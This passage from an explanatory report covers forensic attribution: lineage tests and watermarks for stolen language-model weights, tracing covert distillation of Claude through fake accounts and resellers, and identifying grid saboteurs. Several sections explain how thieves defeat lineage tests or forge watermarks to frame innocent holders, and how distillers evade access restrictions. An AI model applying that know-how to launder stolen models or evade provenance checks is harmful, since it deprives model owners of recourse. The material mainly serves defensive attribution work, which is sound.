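Theft of the weights would make the perpetrator even harder to identify. The research model was unreleased, so investigators who somehow recognised it from its behaviour would have suspected OpenAI, even if somebody had stolen the weights and run the model elsewhere.

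## Can stolen weights be recognised when they turn up elsewhere?

The owner of a stolen model may come across a download or a rival's product that resembles it. Comparing hashes will confirm a match only if the thief changed nothing, and most thieves would have a reason to change something. They might fine-tune the model (train it a little further for a new task), prune it (delete some of the weights), merge it with another model by averaging their weights, or quantise it (store each weight with fewer digits to shrink the file). These changes leave most of the model's value intact.

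The owner needs a lineage test to recognise an altered copy. This is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another's weights. Some tests require the suspect model's weights, while others need only its answers.

### Comparing two sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate sets of random numbers. Software fills a new model with random numbers before training, and models that start from different numbers end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same data. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to refute, is that the two models started from separate sets. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much resemblance as the two models show if the null hypothesis is true.

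The test relies on the order of the computing units inside a model. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If somebody shuffles them and moves their connections along with them, the model gives exactly the same answers. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 57 in one model to resemble unit 57 in an unrelated model. But if one model was made by training the other further, the two units usually do resemble each other, because further training changes the weights without reordering the units.

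Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. They then measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so two unrelated models with ten units each would produce a perfectly ordered pairing about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, and the order needn't match perfectly. A standard formula converts each layer's correlation into a p-value, and the test combines the p-values into one.

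The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

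A thief who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and as far as the researchers can tell, shuffling one set breaks the model unless the other is shuffled in the same way. The second version pairs the units once using each set and checks whether the two pairings agree.

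The test's p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but they behaved like valid p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for every related pair. The test also works on pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept. When the researchers retrained one layer of a Llama 2 descendant from scratch, trying each of the 32 layers in turn, the retrained layer still matched its original every time.

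Other tests on weights score how similar two models are instead of giving a p-value. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) covers 55 pairs of models, including merged ones, and its method separated related from unrelated pairs better than earlier methods did. *SELF* (2025) reports distances under 21 between related models and over 34 between unrelated ones. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.91 for pruned and quantised models and at most 0.23 for unrelated ones.

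That last gap, though wide, is based on only 14 unrelated pairs. A test that gives no false matches in 14 tries could still have a true false-match rate as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Scores can also be misleadingly high or low. *FNF* (2026) reports that a common similarity measure was high even for clearly unrelated models, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based methods gave much lower scores for some fine-tuned models.

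### Asking the suspect model questions

If the suspect model runs inside somebody's product, the owner of the original weights can't examine the suspect's weights but can usually ask it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that the suspect may have inherited from the original model. A wrong answer that both models give and few others do is much better evidence of copying than a shared right answer, because good models tend to agree on right answers.

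The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set. It drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake as the owner's model, and keeps 40 that the owner's model answers wrongly, with confidence, and in the same way when the options are reordered. The owner then puts the 40 questions to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the same wrong answers. In one example, the owner's model was Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A fine-tuned version of it gave the same wrong answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

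Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and quantised ones. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would count as matches, the method found 86 of the related pairs (87.8%) and wrongly matched about seven unrelated ones. The best of four older methods found only 19% of the related pairs, partly because these methods worked poorly when the suspect model received its questions in a different format. One of the four came from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which had recently introduced testing by questions alone.

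These results call for caution because nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the test, and a thief could train the stolen model to answer that public exam differently. Zhang and colleagues also count some distilled models as related, whereas Zhu and colleagues treat a model trained only on another's answers as independent. A match on answers is therefore weaker evidence that somebody copied the weights.

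*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, which gives exact p-values. It measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in the owner's training data, and correlates this with the text's position in the training order. A model memorises text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so a copy of the owner's model should tend to assign higher probabilities to later texts. An unrelated model should show no such pattern beyond chance, because developers normally shuffle their training data.

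The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear with enough texts. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and in all but six the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower. Three of the exceptions had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who escaped the test this way would also have made the stolen model worse. The test also revealed that one widely used research model seems to have been trained on a different dataset from the one listed in its documentation.

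The owner has to know the exact order of its training data, and an outsider checking the result needs to see at least some of it. Many developers would rather not share theirs, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Searching through 10,000 models

A p-value of 0.001 can be conclusive when there is a single suspect. Suppose the owner already thinks there is a 50% chance that a former employee's start-up is using its weights. If the test always detects a real copy, a match at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the probability to 99.9%.

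It is different if the owner has no suspect and simply tests every model it can download. If it tests 10,000 unrelated models at a threshold of 0.001, it should expect:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false matches

If the downloads also include one real copy, the owner will have about eleven matches and won't be able to tell from the threshold alone which one is real.

| Threshold | False matches expected among 10,000 unrelated models | Chance that a match is the one real copy |
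|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A stricter threshold would reduce false matches. The p-values from Zhu and colleagues, and most of those from Kuditipudi and colleagues, are small enough to meet one in any search. Stemma's threshold is harder to tighten because Zhang and colleagues compared only 672 unrelated pairs, too few to measure a false-match rate of one in a million. Stemma could still pick out a hundred candidates for a better test, but Zhang and colleagues warn against using it as the only basis for an accusation.

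A tiny p-value rules out coincidence but not every innocent explanation. If the owner and the suspect both built their models by fine-tuning Llama 2, the models will match even though nobody stole anything. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish this case from one where the suspect's model was derived from the owner's. The owner has to show that the two models share something that Llama 2 lacks. This problem matters less for a laboratory that trains its models from scratch and keeps the weights private, since its models aren't derived from a public one.

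### Marks planted in advance

A watermark is a mark that the owner places in a model, or in one copy of it, to recognise it later. Unlike a lineage test, it can distinguish between copies of the same model, but the owner has to add it before the theft.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a forensic watermark in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. It hides 128 bits in the weights, enough to record the time and the server or data centre that a copy came from. The owner secretly chooses a set of weights and randomly assigns each a plus or a minus, then nudges the weight slightly up for a plus or down for a minus. No single nudge is noticeable. To read the mark, the owner flips the sign of every weight assigned a minus, then averages all the chosen weights. The original values mostly cancel out, but the nudges remain because they are now all positive.

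Each nudge can be small if enough weights are nudged. If the weights in a layer have a standard deviation of σ, averaging R of them leaves random noise of about σ/√R. Brown and colleagues set each nudge to six times that noise, or 6σ/√R. With 10,000 chosen weights, each weight changes by only 0.06σ.

Brown and colleagues encoded a message in a single layer of a model. After fine-tuning, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. A modern GPU can mark a layer in about a tenth of a second, so an owner could mark every copy. But the fine-tuning used only 1.2 million tokens, whereas Llemma went through 750 billion, and the study did not test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

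Owners can also plant a mark in a model's answers, which they can read without access to the weights. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the evidence that AI systems leave behind, gives the example of a model that has memorised one artificial, abnormal piece of data. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses a longer code that identifies the owner. Nearly all the code's bits survived fine-tuning, and at least 96% survived quantisation to four bits per weight. Moderate pruning also did little damage to the code.

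Other marks are more fragile. In *EverTracer* (2025), several kinds of pruning cut a planted mark's success rate below 30%. The paper still calls the remaining signal strong and reliable because its ROC-AUC stayed above 0.74. That seems generous, since at 0.74 an unmarked model looks more suspicious than a marked one about a quarter of the time, which is far too often to accuse anyone.

### Telling a thousand copies apart

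If a laboratory gives copies of a model to 1,000 customers or servers, it needs to mark each copy with its own number to tell which one leaked. Nine bits allow only 512 numbers and ten allow 1,024, so the mark needs at least ten bits, plus spare ones to correct errors. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), researchers made marked variants of several models and fine-tuned ten variants of each. Nearly all the fine-tuned variants with three or seven billion weights kept their marks.

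Ten bits are no longer enough if two holders pool their copies. Say they hold copies 3 and 5, whose marks end in 011 and 101. They can compare the files to find where the marks differ, then mix the files to produce a mark ending in 001 or 111, the mark of copy 1 or copy 7. The thieves don't need to know how the watermark works to make the laboratory accuse an innocent customer.

Longer codes can prevent this. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published one that lets the owner identify at least one of the people who pooled their copies. Its length grows with the square of their number:

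length = 100 × (number of holders who pool)² × ln(1/ε)

Here ε is the chance of wrongly accusing any one innocent holder. To keep the total risk across 1,000 holders at 1%, ε has to be 0.00001, and the logarithm rounds up to 12. If two holders pool their copies, the code needs 100 × 4 × 12 = 4,800 bits. Later codes are considerably shorter. A model with billions of weights can easily hold either kind of code, so the harder problem is making the bits survive whatever the thieves do to the model.

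### Miqu

A watermarked model leaked in January 2024, when somebody posted it on Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Users soon noticed that it was unusually good and that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the leaked file as quantised and watermarked.

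He didn't say how Mistral had found the employee, or whether each customer's copy had a different watermark. If so, the watermark could have led Mistral to the customer but probably not to the employee, because everyone with access there would have had the same copy. Identifying the employee would have required the customer's own records or a confession.

Mensch also said that Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this by comparing Miqu's weights with those of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The p-value was again too small for the software to represent, whereas two unrelated models of the same design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The match was therefore still detectable after both retraining and quantisation. But it showed only that Miqu descended from Llama 2, which thousands of people had downloaded, and the public knows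 that Mistral did the retraining only because Mensch said so.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei presented the model as its own work in its technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's case. It lists six names but no employers, and gives only a shared email address.

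The two models have different designs. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, which contains many small sub-networks and uses only some of them for each word. Yoon and colleagues allege that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, copying its weights into the new design and training it further. In each layer, they calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four blocks that control attention. This gives four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. They then correlate each curve with its counterpart in the other model.

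For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the dozen models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. These models' curves closely followed their parents'.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the claim within days. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. An anonymous GitHub post then backed the accusation. The poster claimed to work on the Pangu team, but no outside party has confirmed that.

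The technical objections concern how often unrelated models would look this similar. Yoon and colleagues showed that related models have similar curves, but a likelihood ratio also needs the probability of such a match between unrelated models, and they give no false-match rate. Their own results include correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute to shared training methods, not descent. A reply on GitHub, which Chinese press reports attributed to Huawei's Pangu team, said the same calculation gave values above 0.8 for several pairs involving a model from Baichuan, another Chinese company. Huawei is not a neutral source, but anyone with the models can repeat the calculation.

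The method also discards almost all the information in the weights, reducing a 48-layer model with billions of weights to 192 numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the curves are smooth, and smooth curves correlate easily. Two curves that both rise steadily from the first layer to the last will have a correlation close to 1, whatever made them rise. The usual p-value for a correlation is therefore of little use here. It tests whether two lists of numbers are unrelated, but two independently trained models can have related lists because their developers used similar settings.

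The correlation of 0.927 justified a closer look but did not establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Both models are public, so outsiders can run better tests, such as the second version of Zhu and colleagues' method, which compares thousands of individual units and allows for changes to a model's design. A conclusive match would mean that Huawei had misdescribed where its model came from, but not that it had stolen secret weights, because Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen2.5-14B.

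### From a match to a thief

A good match proves only that two models share weights, not which came first, so the accused company could reply that the accuser copied from it. An owner with dated checkpoints from its own training run can easily rebut that claim.

Showing who took the weights is harder. Suppose the copy from Dana's laboratory turns up a year later in a start-up's product, and a lineage test leaves no doubt about its origin. Investigators can't tell from the weights whether the start-up ordered the theft or bought the model in good faith, just as xAI couldn't tell from its logs what OpenAI knew. If somebody has posted the weights publicly in the meantime, investigators learn even less from the match, because anyone could have downloaded them.

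A watermark that encoded the time and place would help more. If the laboratory had re-marked each server's copy every hour, investigators could tell which server the file came from and roughly when it was taken, and so which hour of logs to read. But those logs would still lead to the shared maintenance account, which has twenty users.

All these tests also require access to the suspect model's weights or its answers. A thief who posts the weights makes them available to everyone, and one who sells a product built on them has to let customers ask it questions. An intelligence service that runs the model on its own machines, for its own analysts, doesn't have to give outsiders access to either.

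The owner might then have only the text that the thief publishes to test, such as propaganda posts, and would first have to guess whose posts to test. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried two methods that use only published text. The one that needs less computation took several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently low p-values. The other took only a few hundred, but it requires the owner to retrain part of its model several times, and most of the experiments used very small models. It also stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

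## Can copying a model by querying it be traced to an organisation?

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. The rival can also use the stronger model to grade the answers of the model it is training, or to write practice tasks for that model. The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers now often summarise or encrypt to keep it from copiers.

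A model copied through queries has its own weights, so a lineage test that compares weights cannot link it to the original. The owner's only traces of the copying are the requests, which are in the same logs as every other user's.

### Theft or breach of contract

Distillation is a training method that laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission, which US officials call theft when it is large and covert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote of campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

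The opposing view is that this is a breach of contract, because the copier bought answers and then used them in a way the seller had forbidden. Even critics of the practice sometimes describe it this way. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood called distillation attacks violations of the companies' terms of service. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a years-old debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

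"Breach of contract" seems a fair description of querying a model to copy it, but not of how the copiers gained access. Anthropic says the accounts relied on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (codes that let software use somebody's account). Paying with a stolen card is a crime regardless of how the buyer uses the purchase. But the person who used the card may have been a reseller with no interest in training models, so an investigator has to attribute the fraud separately from the copying.

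### Joining the accounts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It didn't say how many accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used hundreds.

| Company | Exchanges | What joined the accounts | What pointed to the company |
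|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Few details given | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Few details given | Request metadata, infrastructure and a match with its product plans |

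Anthropic had to show that many accounts belonged to one campaign, and then show who ran it. The first task is easier. For example, a single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that the accounts are working together.

US security agencies list further signs, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). In a later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every hundred seconds, day and night, a rate that no person could keep up but that is normal for plenty of legitimate software.

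The number of exchanges alone doesn't show that the purpose was distillation, because laboratories also query rival models to compare them with their own. Running ten tests of 3,000 questions five times each would produce as many exchanges as DeepSeek's 150,000. The content of the prompts is better evidence. Some were requests for Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which makes good training data but is of little use for comparing models.

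### From a campaign to a company

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence". It cited internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt), though it didn't say which items it had used. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The metadata that led to DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff sounds like the kind of mistake that has exposed many network intruders. It points first to a person and only then to their employer. A researcher could in principle have been acting alone, but few people would pay for millions of exchanges themselves.

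The published evidence against MiniMax is more mixed. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests somebody was distilling Claude, but hardly helps identify them, because any distiller would want the newest model. The campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans. That evidence is more specific, but other laboratories also release models regularly, and a campaign could fit several of their schedules.

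Suppose two accounts use the same payment card. If the chance of this is 30% when one operator runs both accounts and 0.01% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 3,000, and one operator almost certainly runs both. But if that operator is a reseller with forty equally likely customers, the card doesn't identify which customer sent the prompts.

Now suppose the prompts contain the username of an engineer at one of those customers. If this is 10% likely when that customer sent them and 0.1% likely when another did, the likelihood ratio is 100. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 39 gives a probability of about 72% that the engineer's employer sent the prompts. A second engineer's name from the same customer would raise that above 99%, provided the two slips were independent.

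Anthropic's post describes its evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check how it traced the campaigns to companies, even though Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Anthropic is also the victim, the investigator and a competitor, and it argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for the export controls it supports. These interests don't make the accusation false, but they are a reason for outsiders to want the records.

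Anthropic's logs also don't record what happens to the answers after they leave its servers. Its head of threat intelligence called the Chinese companies' gains "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence of training. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs would show what SenseTime was doing with the answers.

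The September report also gives much larger counts. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic also added Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Xiaomi to the list, with about 3.8 million exchanges between them. Because the periods differ, ranking the companies by total would be misleading. DeepSeek's total was less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate over those 14 days was about half of Alibaba's average.

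### What resellers do to the trail

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so customers there use resellers. Many resellers run "transfer stations", which forward customers' requests to the developer through the reseller's own accounts and send back the answers. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some pay 70 to 90% less than the official price.

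When queries go through a reseller, the developer's log shows the reseller's address, account and payment card. Help Net Security reports that operators also remove identifying information from the requests. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic.

The evidence used to group accounts into a campaign may therefore show only that they belong to customers of the same reseller. Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, but that some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The count for each company depends on how well Anthropic separated this traffic, and its September report doesn't explain how it did so.

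A laboratory may not need to send any requests itself to copy a model. Uren writes that transfer stations sell logs of their users' questions and answers to Chinese model makers, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. In that case the developer sees ordinary questions from thousands of unconnected people but can't see the sale.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect training data. That is plausible, but a reseller that only wanted to make money might also concentrate on models that are hard to get in China. The ownership of the shell company is more important evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say how it established who owns it.

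Like resellers, a developer that forwards its customers' requests to another company's model can confuse attribution. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. Judged by its content, that request would wrongly suggest that the military was knowingly using Claude under a false identity.

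### Official accusations and replies

On 12 February, before Anthropic complained, OpenAI told the House select committee that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions. The News reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation, and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Lawfare notes that Google also reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model in February.

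The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memorandum to government departments that foreign entities based mainly in China had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts in "industrial-scale campaigns". He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to passages quoted by Asia Times. The Next Web says he also promised that the government would share intelligence with US companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Collins writes in *‘Extraction and distillation’* that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

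In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support this. It describes Moonshot forwarding requests mostly to Opus, a different Claude model. The only attempt to distil Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have had other sources.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the same claim about Fable in a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named six companies. The agencies can draw on intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but their advisory contains at least one puzzling detail. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies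 may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or merged several lists. They also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis. Moonshot said Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, The Indian Express reports. That explanation doesn't rule out that its staff queried Claude, since a model can have a better design and also learn from a rival's answers.

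Accounts from people close to the Chinese companies give the accusers some support. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed source who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports a source's claim that Moonshot had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. Such a switch would imply that Moonshot had already been distilling other models. Readers can't assess the anonymous sources, but these accounts don't depend on Anthropic's logs.

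Penalties have come more slowly than accusations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April a House committee advanced a bill to create a public list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them. According to Uren, the administration held back in June from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains that the US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts remote access to advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, so the government can enforce it without attributing a campaign.

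### A model that sounds like another

People sometimes accuse a developer of distilling a rival's model on weak evidence, such as that the developer's model writes like Claude or says it is ChatGPT when asked who made it. The web is full of text copied from chatbots, and a model trained on that text can pick up a rival's phrases, and even its name, even if the developer never queried the rival. Suppose 30% of distilled models sometimes give the other model's name, and 15% of models that weren't distilled do too. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. A careful distiller would also delete the name from the training data, so a model that gives the right name may still have been distilled.

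The answers may also come from a different model than the one named. Anyone who tested Kimi against Claude while Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude might have been comparing Claude with itself. Uren writes that transfer stations cheat by charging for a leading US model and supplying a cheaper one. A laboratory that buys their transcripts could mistakenly believe it is distilling Claude.

A developer could learn more by planting a clue. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A developer could also use this method for tracing, by giving one group of accounts a strange but harmless answer to an obscure question and later asking a rival's new model the same question. If the model gave the same strange answer, the developer would have good evidence that its answers had reached the rival's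 training data. It still wouldn't know who had asked the question, because a reseller could have sold the transcript to a laboratory that had never used those accounts.

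## How are people who attack data centres and power lines identified?

Police have to identify someone who sets fire to a power cable from what the attacker left at the scene, took away from it or passed on the way. The grid operator's instruments record when the power failed and roughly where, but not who was there. Unlike a company that distils a rival's model, the attacker doesn't need an account whose requests the victim can log.

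### What each trace links to

Physical evidence usually leads investigators to an object, such as a van or a phone, before it leads them to a person. They then have to link the object to whoever used it, just as they have to link an account to its user.

| Evidence | What it can link to | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Build, clothing, direction of travel, sometimes a face | Darkness and masks |
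| Number plates and border records | A vehicle, then its owner | Somebody else may have been driving |
| Phone location | A phone near a particular mast | One mast can cover a large area |
| DNA and fingerprints | A person | Police need a sample to compare them with |
| Purchases | A payment card, a delivery address or a shop's camera | Thousands of people buy the same goods |
| Chemical residues | A home, vehicle or piece of clothing | The substance may have lawful uses |
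| Letters | An author | The author may not be the attacker |

DNA comes closest to identifying a person, but it doesn't show when the person was there. A glove found under a burnt cable may belong to someone who lost it a month earlier. Fire and the water used to put it out can also destroy a sample or leave only a partial profile. Police who search a large database for a partial profile should expect some matches by chance, just as a model's owner should when testing thousands of downloaded models.

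Phone records are most useful when police can compare records from more than one attack. A city mast may serve thousands of phones in one night, but very few of those will also have been near a second attack in another town.

Five recent European cases had reached very different stages by early December 2026. In none of them has a court convicted anyone.

| Attack | Suspects | How far the finding reaches |
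|---|---|---|
| Power cables at Adlershof, Berlin, September 2025 | Four people under investigation | Suspected individuals |
| Power cables at Lichterfelde, Berlin, January 2026 | Police have reportedly identified some, but haven't named them | The name of a group |
| High-voltage lines in three German states, September 2026 | One man in custody | A person, apparently without a sponsor |
| Starlink station in Poland, September 2026 | Two alleged arsonists and an alleged organiser in custody | Individuals, with Russia as the suspected sponsor |
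| Starlink equipment near Sofia and in Vilnius, October 2026 | Two men in custody | Individuals, with Russia as the suspected sponsor |

### The man who signed his letters

At the start of September 2026, somebody tried to cause short circuits on power lines near coal-fired power stations in western and eastern Germany. Several units at a power station in Bergheim, near Cologne, shut down for days, but no customers lost power, according to Connor (2026) in *Germany*. At first the authorities had little idea who was responsible. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that the interior minister of Brandenburg, one of the affected states, said he couldn't rule out foreign actors or left-wing extremists.

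ZDFheute's *Sabotage des Stromnetzes* describes two letters to several media organisations claiming responsibility for sabotaging the power grid. Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Anschlägen auf Stromversorgung* (2026) reports that the letters were signed with a name and address, which led police to a 48-year-old man from Gevelsberg, a town in the Ruhr region. He wasn't at home, but the search reportedly found traces of explosives.

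Armed police found and raided a truck that they thought he had used in the attacks, but he wasn't there either, F-NEWS's *Stromsaboteur Daniel V. gefasst* reports. The truck gave investigators a second place to look for residues and fingerprints, and losing it presumably made it harder for him to travel. Police then published two photographs of him, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sabotage an Stromleitungen* (2026). On 8 September, about a week after the attacks began, officers spotted him near another power station and arrested him. Balkan Green Energy News cites reports that he was carrying explosives.

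A signature alone is poor evidence, because anyone can sign somebody else's name to a letter. But a person who wanted to frame this man would also have had to put explosives in his home and persuade him to go to a power station with more of them. Police used the signature to decide where to search, and the searches and the arrest then corroborated it.

Federal prosecutors took over the case two days after the arrest. Berliner Abendblatt's *Sabotage am Stromnetz* reports that a judge at Germany's Federal Court of Justice had put a federal arrest warrant into effect by early October. The man remained in custody on suspicion of sabotage and of disrupting public services, but prosecutors had not announced an indictment. They still have to establish which of the attacks he carried out. Officials believe he acted alone, which is also the claim made in the letters.

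Police were able to move quickly partly because the man hadn't stopped. They have far fewer chances to catch an attacker who strikes once and goes home. The interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia said the man was still travelling and wanted to continue. Similarly, in April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that police arrested a suspect hours later as he allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters.

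### What a claim of responsibility is worth

Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the September letters contained details that only the perpetrator could know. Checking for such details is the best test of a claim of responsibility, but it works only if police have kept some of them from the public.

Suppose investigators have withheld three details, and an outsider has a one in ten chance of guessing each. The outsider would get all three right one time in a thousand. If a real attacker would get all three right nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 900. But if a newspaper has already printed two of the details, an outsider has to guess only the third, and the ratio falls to 9.

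The timing of a claim matters for the same reason. Lubrano mentions an email claiming responsibility for the sabotage of French railway lines during the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics. The email came a few days after the attack, when anyone who read the news could have described much of what happened.

Even a letter with the right details shows only that its writer knew about the attack. The writer could be the attacker, an accomplice, or a friend the attacker told.

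Investigators can also compare the vocabulary, spelling mistakes and argument structure of a claim of responsibility with those of earlier texts from the same group. This comparison is strongest when the earlier texts are secret, because an impostor can study published ones, just as the makers of Olympic Destroyer copied code that security firms had described in public.

A small group may falsely claim responsibility for an attack to get publicity. An opponent may make a false claim in a group's name to discredit it, and a foreign sponsor may use one to make police look for local radicals.

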